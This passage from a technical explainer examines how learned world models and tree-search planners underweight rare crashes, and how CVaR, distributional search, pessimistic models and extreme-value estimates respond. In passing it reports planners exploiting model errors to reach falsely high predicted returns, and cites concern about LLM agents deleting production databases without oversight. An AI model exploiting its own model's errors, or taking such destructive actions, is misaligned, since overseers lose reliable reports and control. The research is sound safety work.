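| | Safe trip | Crash | Average | Converted back | Crash risk above which the detour looks better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 10 | −1,000 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.6% |
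| MuZero in Atari | 2.33 | −31.6 | 1.99 | 7.9 | 3.2% |
| DreamerV3, first version | 2.40 | −6.91 | 2.30 | 9.0 | 8.5% |

The detour always gives a reward of 4, and both methods preserve that value. An agent that relies on either compressed average therefore prefers the shortcut, even after unlimited training. With MuZero's scale, the loss would have to exceed about 9,600 before the agent preferred the detour, compared with 590 for a true average. With the first version of DreamerV3, no loss would be large enough, because the lowest bucket corresponds to a loss of about 485 million, and even that would leave the shortcut valued at 7.8.

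Designers have a practical reason to compress targets. Hafner and colleagues point out that large targets can make training with squared error diverge, and that absolute error slows learning. Compression can also make estimates too pessimistic. A gamble that pays 1,000 with probability 0.01 and otherwise loses 10 is worth 0.1 on average, but its value under MuZero's scale is −7.9. Compression reduces the weight of rare extremes in both directions, so it makes an agent overlook rare large gains as well as disasters.

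For Dreamer, the distortion matters only when a single prediction has to average outcomes with and without the crash. If an imagined run draws the crash and the latent state marks it, the reward network can predict −1,000 for that state, and the actor learns from the full penalty. But if the crash could happen only after the imagined run ends, the critic has to combine both outcomes in one value.

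The final version of DreamerV3 appears to have removed the problem. It spaces its buckets unevenly on the original scale and averages the original values, which would give the shortcut a value of −0.1. This makes the estimate more sensitive to small errors. If the network assigns a probability of 0.5% instead of 1% to the buckets near −1,000, the shortcut's value rises by about 5 points, enough to change the decision.

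### Fifty draws

Suppose the data, the model and the values are all correct, and the search estimates the shortcut's value by drawing outcomes from the model. The results below are for a search that has 50 simulations, as MuZero did for Atari, and uses them all on the shortcut, drawing an outcome in each.

| Crashes among 50 draws | Probability | Average for the shortcut | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
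| 0 | 60.5% | 10 | shortcut |
| 1 | 30.6% | −10.2 | detour |
| 2 | 7.6% | −30.4 | detour |
| 3 or more | 1.4% | −50.6 or lower | detour |

These random-sampling estimates are unbiased. Weighted by their probabilities, the averages in the table come to −0.1, the true value, because searches that draw a crash underestimate the shortcut's value by enough to offset the overestimates from searches that miss it. But the agent acts on one search at a time. It takes the wrong road after 61% of searches, and the wide margin by which it rejects the shortcut after the other 39% brings no extra benefit.

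The overreaction also does harm when the shortcut is the better choice, as it is when a crash loses 500. A single crash among 50 draws then lowers the shortcut's estimated value to −0.2, so the agent takes the detour in 39% of searches and gives up some reward each time.

A tree search also runs fewer simulations of actions that look bad, which biases its estimates. Suppose a search stops sampling the shortcut after the first crash it draws, and otherwise makes all 50 draws. No later draws offset an unlucky early crash, so the estimate averages about −31 over many searches, which is too low. Yet 61% of searches draw no crash and still estimate 10, which is too high.

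More draws reduce the error rate, though not steadily. With 168 draws, one crash is enough to bring the shortcut's average below 4, and the search chooses wrongly 18% of the time. With 169, one crash leaves the average at 4.02, so two are needed to bring it below 4, and the error rate jumps to 50%. It falls to about 7% with 1,000 draws and 4% with 1,600. According to *SCARCE* (2026), a paper on estimating rare failures of AI systems, simple sampling needs on the order of ten million runs to estimate a probability near 1 in 100,000 with a relative error of 10%. The formula behind that estimate gives about 9,900 draws for the 1% crash.

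The neutral search by Ozair and colleagues doesn't draw at random, but picks the code with the highest ratio of probability to visits plus one. For a safe code at 99% and a crash code at 1%, the search visits the crash for the first time when

$$\frac{0.99}{N_{\text{safe}}+1} < \frac{0.01}{1},$$

which takes 99 visits to the safe code. With fewer visits than that, this rule misses the crash every time, whereas random draws would catch it in some searches. The hundredth visit goes to the crash, and the average is then exactly −0.1. The estimate climbs above 4 again from the 169th visit until the second crash at the 200th, and after that the decision stays correct.

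So the deterministic rule does better than Stochastic MuZero's random draws in long searches and worse in short ones. Under either rule, most chance nodes get only as many visits as they would in a short search, because the search spreads its 1,200 simulations over the whole tree. A node two or three actions deep may get five visits. Five random draws miss a 1% crash 95% of the time, and the deterministic rule always misses it in five visits.

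An error in the data repeats more consistently than an error in the search. An agent whose records contain no crash takes the shortcut on every trip until it has an accident. An agent with a correct model and 50 fresh draws per trip takes the shortcut on about 61% of trips, so its behaviour looks inconsistent and an observer might notice the problem sooner.

### Small risks on long trips

Many dangers are rarer than 1% at any one moment but last much longer. A risk of 0.1% per step adds up over 500 steps to

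$$1 - 0.999^{500} \approx 39\%.$$

A model that leaves this danger out is still right about 99.9% of individual steps. If a model includes the danger but predicts a risk of 0.05% per step instead of 0.1%, it underestimates the risk for the whole trip as 22% instead of 39%.

An imagined run of 15 steps, like those in DreamerV3, has only a 1.5% chance of containing the accident. The critic has to account for the other 485 steps, and this is where averaging compressed values causes the largest errors. Suppose the trip yields 10 if it succeeds and −1,000 if it doesn't. At the end of the imagined run, the true expected result is about −378. A critic trained on the final results with the averaging of the first DreamerV3 would estimate about −2. Discounting further reduces the weight of the accident. With Hafner and colleagues' discount factor of 0.997, a loss 500 steps away counts for 22% of its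 size.

The way a search proposes actions can limit its reach as much as the number of steps. Aguilar Martín found that if the planner picks each imagined action independently at random, pushes to the left and right mostly cancel, so the imagined cart barely moves and never gets near the wall or the larger reward. A planner with the correct model and one whose model lacks the wall then rank all candidate plans identically, and comparing them would make the missing wall look harmless. The difference appeared only after Aguilar Martín made the planner hold each action for several steps.

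*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) raises the same concern about language models that act as agents. It argues that rare events, such as a single run in which an agent deletes a production database, can dominate safety concerns as these agents work for longer without human oversight. These agents generate text and don't plan with a latent world model, but small risks accumulate with repetition in the same way.

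### Choosing the route whose danger is missing

The agent is more likely to find an overrated route when it has several risky routes to choose from instead of one. Suppose there are five shortcuts, each with a 1% risk of disaster and 100 recorded trips. Each shortcut has a 37% chance of having no recorded disasters, and there is a 90% chance that at least one of the five has none. The planner then picks such a shortcut, with a predicted reward of 10 and a true average of −0.1. The planner introduces the bias towards overrated routes by choosing the highest predicted reward. The model itself isn't biased towards safety in this example, since it overestimates the risk on some routes and underestimates it on others.

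A planner that optimises continuous movements compares thousands of options, and its search can move outside the training data. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes how this happens with models trained on expert behaviour. The planner looks for actions that improve its objective, whether or not an expert would take them. These actions lead the model to latent states that were rare or absent in training, where its errors are large, and the errors accumulate over the imagined run. In Aguilar Martín's cart task, only 1.9% of the states and actions that the misled planner queried were in the region where the acceptance test could provably detect an error like the missing wall.

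Some planners find a good plan and then optimise it into a bad one. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) tested this on published latent world models by executing the plan after every round of a single search. Of the problems solved by the plan from at least one round, it measures the share that the final plan failed. The search caused these failures, because it had already found a working plan and replaced it with one that the model rated higher. Limiting the actions to a permitted range removed only some of these failures. The paper also cites an earlier case in which the real return fell from round to round while the predicted return stayed high.

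*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports an example from a robot task. When the gripper missed a cube, the LeWM model predicted that the cube would attach itself to the arm, and the planner exploited this prediction. A better search could not have fixed this error. The researchers collected the planner's runs, including its failures, continued training the model on them and retrained the planner. On the harder version of the task, success rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with LeWM and from 66.6% to 84.8% with a second model, PLDM. However, missed grasps are common and easy to collect, while applying the same procedure to the shortcut would require the agent to crash.

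Poor control can result from the search as well as the model. *CriticJEPA* (2026) reports better control with the same learned dynamics after changing only how the planner generates and evaluates plans.

### Producing a disaster and predicting how often it happens

These experiments with latent planners measured task success or failed plans, not whether the models gave rare events the right probabilities. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), which covers video-based world models, distinguishes getting those probabilities right from being able to generate rare events at all. A video generator can show a pedestrian stepping in front of a car on request, and the clip may be useful for training, but a planner can't use it to estimate how likely the pedestrian is to do so.

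Best-of-many scores, such as the one Ozair and colleagues used for their maze model, can hide the fact that a model underestimates a rare outcome. If a model gives a crash its true probability of 1%, the chance that at least one of 1,000 continuations contains a crash is 99.996%. If the model halves that probability, the chance is still 99.3%, but the planner would now take the shortcut.

*A Patient World Model for Early Forecasting of Digital Health Campaign Outcomes* (2026) measured accuracy on a rare outcome, and its result favours world models. It compared a world model with a conventional baseline on two outcomes in the same patients, one about ten times as frequent as the other. For the more frequent outcome, a diagnosis, the world model's error was 4.5–7.5%, close to the baseline's 6.0–9.2%. The world model had a decisive advantage only on the rare outcome. According to the paper,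 a handful of rare events is too little data for a network to learn much about what distinguishes patients, but a world model also learns from the plentiful data on everything else that happens to them.

An experiment that removed one part of the training supports this. The removal changed the results for the rare outcome by about a factor of ten and did not affect those for the diagnosis. In a smaller trial with 30,000 patients, the world model was also two to five times as accurate on diagnoses, but that advantage disappeared with the full data. So learning to predict common events may improve a model's forecasts of rare ones when examples are scarce. But this was a forecasting task, with no planner searching for cases the model gets wrong.

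## Planning for the worst outcomes instead of the average

To make an agent refuse the 500-point version of the shortcut, a designer has to replace average return with another objective. One option is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst x% of outcomes, where the designer chooses x.

### The worst 5%

Call the chosen share $\tau$. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expected Values*, define the CVaR of a random return $X$ as

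$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(X) = \frac{1}{\tau}\int_0^\tau F_X^{-1}(u)\,du,$$

where $F_X^{-1}(u)$ is the $u$-quantile, the return that separates the worst fraction $u$ of outcomes from the rest. At $\tau = 1$ this is the ordinary average, and as $\tau$ approaches zero it approaches the worst possible return.

With a finite list of outcomes, one can do the sum by hand. Sort the outcomes from worst to best, take them in that order until their probabilities add up to $\tau$, and average what is there. For the shortcut at 5%, the crash supplies one percentage point and safe trips supply the other four:

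$$\frac{0.01 \times (-1000) + 0.04 \times 10}{0.05} = -192.$$

| Loss in a crash | Average return of the shortcut | CVaR of the shortcut at 5% | Detour, on either measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.1 | −192 | 4 |
| 500 | 4.9 | −92 | 4 |
| 20 | 9.7 | 4 | 4 |

The last row is the break-even point. An agent that maximises the average accepts a 1% risk of losing up to 590 points, while a CVaR agent at the 5% level refuses once the loss exceeds 20. Refusing at that threshold lowers its average return by 5.7 points per trip. The exact level matters little in the 500-point version. The shortcut's CVaR there is $10 - 5.1/\tau$ for any $\tau$ of at least 1%, so the agent prefers the detour at every level below 85%.

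The definition requires finding a quantile first. Han and Zhu (2026), in *RCSP*, a planner for mobile robots, give an equivalent form that avoids this. Rewritten for returns, it is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(X) = \max_\eta \Big\{\eta - \tfrac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta - X,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

The number $\eta$ is a candidate threshold for the worst share, and the second term subtracts a penalty for every return below it. For the shortcut, the best threshold is 10, which gives $10 - 0.01 \times 1010/0.05 = -192$ again. This form contains only an ordinary average, so a program can estimate it from samples and adjust $\eta$ as it goes.

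### One tail for the whole run, or one at every step

When a run has several steps, there are two ways to apply CVaR. Static CVaR looks at the total return of each complete run and averages the worst 5% of runs. Nested CVaR works backwards through the steps, like the Bellman equation, but with CVaR where that equation has an average:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathrm{CVaR}_\tau\big(R + \gamma V(S')\big), \qquad V(s) = \max_a Q(s,a).$$

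Suppose an agent commits to taking the shortcut several times, each with an independent 1% risk of losing 1,000. For two trips, static and nested CVaR are both −384, because runs with a crash make up less than 5% of all runs and so all fall within the worst 5%. For ten trips, they make up more than 5%. Static CVaR is then about −1,000, since a run in the worst 5% typically contains one crash. Nested CVaR is $10 \times (-192) = -1920$, as if two of the ten trips ended in a crash.

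Static CVaR is easier to explain to the people who bear the risk, but it can make a plan depend on dangers that have already passed. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the car is wrecked before it reaches the fork, at a loss of 1,000, and that a crash on the shortcut would lose 500. At the start of the trip, static CVaR at 5% is the same for both routes, because the early wrecks already fill the worst 5% of outcomes. An agent that recalculates at the fork gets −92 for the shortcut and 4 for the detour, so it takes the detour. Nested CVaR ranks the detour higher from the start. Trinh and colleagues call it time-consistent for this reason, and they chose it as the target for their search.

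### A tree search that stores distributions

Ordinary tree search stores only an average and a visit count on each branch, which isn't enough to compute a CVaR. Trinh and colleagues therefore propose two methods that store a distribution of results on every action branch. CATSO (Categorical Thompson Sampling with Optimism) counts how many results fell nearest to each point on a grid of values. PATSO (Particle Thompson Sampling with Optimism) keeps the results themselves as weighted particles and merges the two closest when it reaches a memory limit.

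To select an action, the program first perturbs each branch's stored weights at random, by a lot if the branch has few visits and by less as visits accumulate. This technique is known as Thompson sampling, and it gives uncertain actions an occasional chance to look good. The program computes the CVaR $\tilde c_\tau(s,a)$ of each perturbed distribution and takes the action with the highest

$$\tilde c_\tau(s,a) + C\,\frac{N(s)^{1/4}}{N(s,a)^{1/2}},$$

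where $N$ counts visits and the second term is an exploration bonus. It then draws a reward and a next state from a simulator, continues from there, and adds the reward plus the discounted value of the next state to the branch's distribution.

Unlike an action, a state stores only one number, the visit-weighted average of its actions' CVaR scores, so the program doesn't have to combine whole distributions at every level of the tree. When the search ends, the agent takes the action at the root with the highest CVaR.

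Storing the distribution also makes a rare crash affect the planner's choice over more draws. With the original loss of 1,000, a single crash keeps the shortcut's average below the detour's 4 only until the 169th draw, but it keeps the shortcut's CVaR at 5% below 4 until the 3,367th. With 169 draws, comparing CVaR instead of averages therefore lowers the error rate from 50% to 18%. These figures leave out the random perturbation and the bonus. In a search of 50 draws, storing the distribution doesn't help, because most such searches draw no crash.

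Trinh and colleagues prove that the expected error of the value at the root shrinks with the number of simulations $n$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\hat V_n(s_0) - V(s_0)|\,\big] \le \frac{C'}{\sqrt n}.$$

Quadrupling the number of simulations halves the bound. The theorem covers trees of fixed depth with bounded rewards, finitely many possible next states, and a single best action at every state. It doesn't specify the constant $C'$, so a designer can't use it to calculate how many simulations a given 1% risk requires. The representation adds its own error, proportional to $1/\tau$. At $\tau = 0.05$, the bound on the error from a coarse grid or merged particles is 20 times as large as it would be for the average.

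### Fewer falls, at a price

The tests compared CATSO and PATSO with three planners that store single numbers: UCT (the standard form of tree search) and two variants. All of them planned with 10,000 to 100,000 simulations in five small tasks. For each of 50 random seeds, Trinh and colleagues then ran 200 test episodes and counted how many contained a catastrophe.

| Task and catastrophe | Three average-based planners | CATSO | PATSO |
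|---|---|---|---|
| Windy gridworld: falling off a cliff | 7.7–8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guarded maze: a severe penalty from a guard | 60.0–61.7 | 1.32 | 0 |
| Betting game: bankruptcy | 21.1–23.1 | 2.0 | 8.5 |
| Treasure: failing after going for it | 119.8–120.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Driving: the largest cost on a risky road | 2.8–3.4 | 3.4 | 0 |

UCT fell off the cliff in 8.08 of 200 episodes and incurred the guard's penalty in 61.7, so both new planners made a large difference in those tasks. In the driving task, however, CATSO's routes were no safer than those of the average-based planners, even though its value estimate at the root was the most accurate of all five.

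The driving task may be a poor test of the idea. The appendix gives the largest cost a probability of 0.4, although Trinh and colleagues describe the extreme penalties as rare. The published costs average 4.8 for a stretch of highway, 4 for a lane and 3.4 for a street. If all stretches count equally, a planner that minimises the average cost has no reason to use the highway, which would explain why even the ordinary planners had so few catastrophes in this task.

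Most of the other catastrophes are common too. The average-based planners went bankrupt in about 11% of betting episodes, met a severe guard penalty in about 30% of maze episodes, and failed in 60% of treasure episodes. A short search would sample such outcomes many times. Only the gridworld, where the wind has a 2% chance of dragging the agent down from a windy cell, provides evidence about disasters as rare as the crash on the shortcut. The result there is clear, but the planner had tens of thousands of simulations for a tiny map.

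All five planners also sampled outcomes from the true rules of each task, and Trinh and colleagues leave learned models to future work. They tuned $\tau$ separately for each task, choosing among four values from 0.05 to 0.25, although $\tau$ is supposed to express how much risk the designer accepts. The search optimises nested CVaR, but the tests measured static CVaR, which favours somewhat different behaviour.

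Their full table of results lists no average returns, so it doesn't show what the caution cost. For the treasure task one can work it out. The agent can take a sure reward of 2, or go for a treasure that pays 500 with probability 0.4 and otherwise loses 10. A noisy hint arrives on the way, but even an agent that ignores it earns

$$0.4 \times 500 + 0.6 \times (-10) = 194$$

on average. CATSO and PATSO take the 2.

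### How much a disaster should count

The treasure example is a good argument for maximising the average. Failure has a probability of 60%, so at $\tau = 0.25$ the worst quarter of outcomes consists entirely of losses of 10, and the prize doesn't affect the calculation. The agent would turn down five million points for a sure 2, to avoid a loss that it could make up with six more sure rewards.

Defenders of expected value can also argue that the average already accounts for disasters. If a crash really loses 500 points, the shortcut's average of 4.9 includes that loss, and an agent that still refuses the shortcut is counting it twice. A company that sends cars on 10,000 separate trips can expect to earn about 9,000 more points by the shortcut than by the detour, with only about a 4% chance of ending up behind.

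Expected value can also account for irreversible losses if the planner looks far enough ahead. Suppose a crash loses 500 points and also puts the car out of service for good. The shortcut is 0.9 points better per trip on average, but it carries a 1% chance of losing everything the car would have earned later. Once those later trips are worth more than 90 points, about as much as 23 detours, an agent that maximises the average takes the detour without a special objective.

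These replies depend on numbers that are hard to get. The fleet calculation assumes that crashes are independent. If all the cars share an undetected fault, they crash together, and averaging over trips gives no protection. The irreversibility calculation assumes an accurate value for a long future, and a planner with a short horizon or a heavy discount will set that value too low. The crash probability is estimated from a handful of recorded crashes, if there are any. Even with better estimates, there would still be a reason for caution, because a good average across the fleet does not help the passenger in a car that crashes.

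CVaR gives some protection against such errors. With a loss of 1,000, a CVaR agent at the 5% level wrongly takes the shortcut only if its model estimates the risk at below 0.03%, compared with 0.6% for an agent that maximises the average. A designer who doubts the model's estimates may reasonably want that margin. The drawback is that CVaR applies the same margin to an easily assessed loss of 10.

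An objective that combines the average with a CVaR avoids some of this. Han and Zhu score each command by the robot's average progress minus a multiple of the CVaR of a separate measure of danger. A similar score for the returns here adds the average and the CVaR with equal weight. In the 500-point version, the shortcut then scores $4.9 - 92 = -87.1$ and the detour 8, so the agent stays off the shortcut. The treasure scores $194 - 10 = 184$ and the sure reward 4, so the agent goes for the treasure. The designer still has to choose the weight, but any weight on the CVaR between about 0.01 and 16 gives the same two decisions. Trinh and colleagues cite another compromise, an earlier tree search that maximises the average while limiting the CVaR of the accumulated cost.

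Planning for the single worst outcome would be simpler than any of these, but Han and Zhu argue that a planner using sampled futures would then base its whole plan on one freak sample. A robot that plans this way may brake, hesitate or never finish its route, even when nearly all of its sampled futures are safe.

### A crash the model doesn't contain

None of these objectives helps an agent whose model omits the crash. Every return in the model's worst 5% is then 10, so the shortcut's CVaR is 10 and the agent takes it. A model that keeps only the correct average, −0.1, also omits the tail. Kastner and colleagues showed that this problem is general.

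A third way of writing CVaR shows how much model error it can absorb. Let outcome $i$ have return $x_i$ and probability $p_i$ in the model. Then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(X) = \min_{q}\ \sum_i q_i x_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad 0 \le q_i \le \frac{p_i}{\tau},\ \ \sum_i q_i = 1.$$

This is the dual form, which describes an opponent who can change the model's probabilities to hurt the agent but can't multiply any of them by more than $1/\tau$. At the 5% level, that limit is 20. The opponent raises the probability of a crash from 1% to 20% and leaves 80% for safe trips, so the average becomes $0.2 \times (-1000) + 0.8 \times 10 = -192$. Maximising CVaR is therefore the same as maximising the average under the opponent's probabilities, which can make any disaster up to 20 times as likely as the model predicts.

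Nested CVaR came out so much lower over ten trips because it gives the opponent a new factor of 20 at every step, whereas static CVaR allows only one for the whole run.

The table applies this to models that underestimate the crash. Two of its rows use the smallest probability that DreamerV3's mixing rule allows for any class, although DreamerV3 itself maximises the average.

| Crash probability in the model | Average return of the shortcut | Crash probability after reweighting | CVaR at 5% | CVaR agent's choice |
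|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct) | −0.1 | 20% | −192 | detour |
| 0.5% | 4.95 | 10% | −91 | detour |
| 0.031% (floor with 32 classes) | 9.7 | 0.62% | 3.7 | detour |
| 0.016% (floor with 64 classes) | 9.8 | 0.31% | 6.8 | shortcut |
| 0% | 10 | 0% | 10 | shortcut |

If the model assigns a crash zero probability, multiplying that probability by twenty still gives zero. Giving every outcome at least a small probability can be enough to keep the agent off the shortcut, but only if one of the model's outcomes represents a crash and the model correctly predicts how bad it would be.

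CATSO has a similar floor because it starts every point on its grid with a count of one. If the grid were fixed and reached down to −1,000, the search would give some weight to a crash it had never sampled. In the experiments, however, Trinh and colleagues used a grid that started tiny and expanded only to cover results that had already occurred in the search.

Han and Zhu's navigation planner, built for robots that might enter a doorway just before a moving obstacle blocks it, illustrates both the floor and its limits. The planner keeps a short list of guesses about how nearby obstacles move, such as standing still, moving at various speeds, giving way, or moving aggressively. It reweights the guesses as observations come in but keeps every weight above zero. It then samples possible futures and scores each command by the mixed objective described above. A separate safety filter checks the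 command before the robot carries it out.

If an obstacle behaves like none of the guesses, its behavior is missing from all the sampled futures, whatever weights the planner uses. Han and Zhu's theory assumes the guessed model is correct, and they write that the results "do not constitute a closed-loop real-world safety guarantee".

Their experiments give CVaR only modest support. In 60 simulated runs through bottlenecks, the complete planner always reached the goal without a collision. A version that used the same filter but replaced CVaR with the average risk succeeded in all but one run (98.3%). With CVaR but no filter, the robot reached the goal in 18% of runs and collided in 47%, so most of the complete planner's success seems to come from the filter. On DynaBARN, a public benchmark, the complete planner succeeded in 80% of runs, while two established controllers that don't use CVaR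 reached 97% and 93%.

### Models trained to look for trouble

Another approach is to make the model itself pessimistic. RAMBO, published by Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes in 2022, learns from a fixed set of recordings. It trains its model both to predict the recorded transitions well and to make the agent's current policy do badly. Fitting the recorded transitions keeps the model accurate where there is plenty of data, but in situations with little data it can predict bad outcomes, so the agent learns to avoid those situations.

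At the fork, a model of this kind could predict a crash that the recordings don't contain, which CVaR can't do on its own. Suppose the recordings hold 30 safe trips. A model that gives each trip a 1% risk of a crash explains them almost as well as one that gives no risk, with a total penalty of only $-30\ln 0.99 \approx 0.3$ nats. After 10,000 safe trips the penalty would be about 100 nats, which would rule out the 1% estimate. But this works only if the network can produce a crash and training finds it.

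*One Risk to Rule Them All* (2023), by the same three researchers, combines this concern with risk aversion. It trains several models on the same recordings and applies a risk measure to their joint predictions, so that both randomness in the environment and disagreement between the models count against an action. Suppose one of five models predicts a 1% chance of a crash on the shortcut and the other four predict none. Their combined prediction is 0.2%. The average return is about 8, so an ordinary agent takes the shortcut, but the CVaR at 5% is about −30. If all five models learned from the same 30 safe trips and none predicts a crash, their predictions agree and the CVaR is 10.

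*World Models as Adversaries* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2026) applies adversarial modelling to driving. It starts with a world model that predicts how the surrounding vehicles will move, and adds a switch that turns a vehicle from ordinary traffic into an attacker. The attackers learn to lower the planner's score, with at most two active in a scene. To measure the harm one attacker did, the program replays the scene with that vehicle switched back to ordinary traffic and compares the scores. Another network estimates whether a second attacker would make the attack more harmful.

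The researchers then freeze the attackers and train the planner against them. Each scene has two versions, one with a single attacker and one with a pair, and the program gives the pair a probability $p$. For each version, it measures regret, which is how much worse the new planner does than the original under the same attack, and then computes the CVaR of the two regrets. If the pair causes more regret, the definition of CVaR raises its training weight from $p$ to $p/\tau$, capped at 1. With $p = 5\%$ and $\tau = 20\%$, for example, the pair gets a weight of 25%.

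The tail weighting appears to help on hard scenes. On the hard scenes of nuPlan, a driving benchmark, the planner scored 80.05 with traffic that doesn't react to it, compared with 77.45 for the original planner. Two versions without the tail weighting scored 77.4 and 76.8. On randomly chosen scenes, all three versions scored between 90.5 and 90.8, so the improvement on hard scenes did not make ordinary driving worse. Without a separate penalty for drifting away from the original planner, the score on random scenes fell to 88.6.

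These numbers don't measure how well the planner handles real rare accidents, because $p$ is the network's confidence that a second attacker would do extra harm, not a frequency on real roads. The planner therefore learns to handle attacks that the model can generate and scores as effective. This leaves out accidents that don't involve an attack by another vehicle, such as a burst tyre or a falling rock.

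Nie and colleagues also bound the error from attacks that their selection procedure misses. The bound grows with the probability that an unrestricted worst-case opponent would assign to those attacks. Such an opponent would put most of its probability on the most harmful attacks, so if the procedure misses the worst one, the bound is very loose. The researchers name the accuracy of the world model as a limitation and claim no formal safety guarantee.

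### Estimating disasters from near-disasters

At very strict risk levels, even a correct model yields few relevant samples. If a program generates 50,000 runs and the designer cares about the worst 0.1%, the CVaR estimate uses only 50 of them. With extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that insurers and flood engineers use, the estimate can also draw on moderately bad outcomes. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, build this theory into the training of neural-network policies.

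The method works with losses, so large numbers are bad. It picks a threshold $u$ and fits a standard curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, to the amounts by which losses exceed it. The curve has a scale $\sigma$ and a shape $\xi$, and a larger shape means that extreme losses are more common. With $s$ as the probability of exceeding $u$ divided by the tail fraction $\tau$, the estimated CVaR is

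$$u + \frac{\sigma}{1-\xi}\left[1 + \frac{s^{\xi}-1}{\xi}\right].$$

Suppose 5% of losses exceed 100, the fitted scale is 50 and the shape is 0.2. For the worst 0.1%, $s = 0.05/0.001 = 50$ and the estimated average loss is about 533. If the fitted shape is 0.3, the estimate rises to about 703. When there are few moderate losses to fit, both curves may fit them about equally well, so the extrapolated estimate can be far off.

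The program chooses the threshold automatically, using a series of statistical tests. If the curve doesn't fit above any candidate threshold, the program uses the plain average of the worst samples instead. The proof that Pérez Mendoza and Godin's estimate converges on the true CVaR assumes that the true losses follow the curve, but they point out that passing the tests doesn't prove this.

Their main experiment trains a network to hedge a financial option by trading the underlying share so that gains offset what the option's seller may have to pay. The simulated share price occasionally jumps, which can make the option very expensive for the seller. One policy was trained with the extrapolated CVaR and another with the plain sample version, both for the worst 0.1% of outcomes. On 100,000 ordinary price paths, the two performed about the same, each with an average error of −1.31. On 3,000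 paths selected because the option's payoff was in its top 0.1%, extrapolation reduced the average hedging error from 17.49 to 10.03 and the largest from 114 to 84. The researchers warn that this doesn't imply an equal reduction in overall risk, since the second test contains only extreme paths.

Both policies trained on paths from the same simulator that produced the test paths, so the experiment doesn't test a learned model that gets the jumps wrong. Extrapolation also needs a continuous scale on which moderate losses lead up to severe ones. If a car often slides 20 centimetres on ice and sometimes 50, those slides give some information about how often it will slide a metre into the ditch. But at the fork a safe trip always earns exactly 10, so a thousand safe trips contain no moderate losses to fit. A designer could record near misses instead, such as the distance to the edge of the road,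 but these records would not reveal a crack that stays hidden until the bridge collapses.
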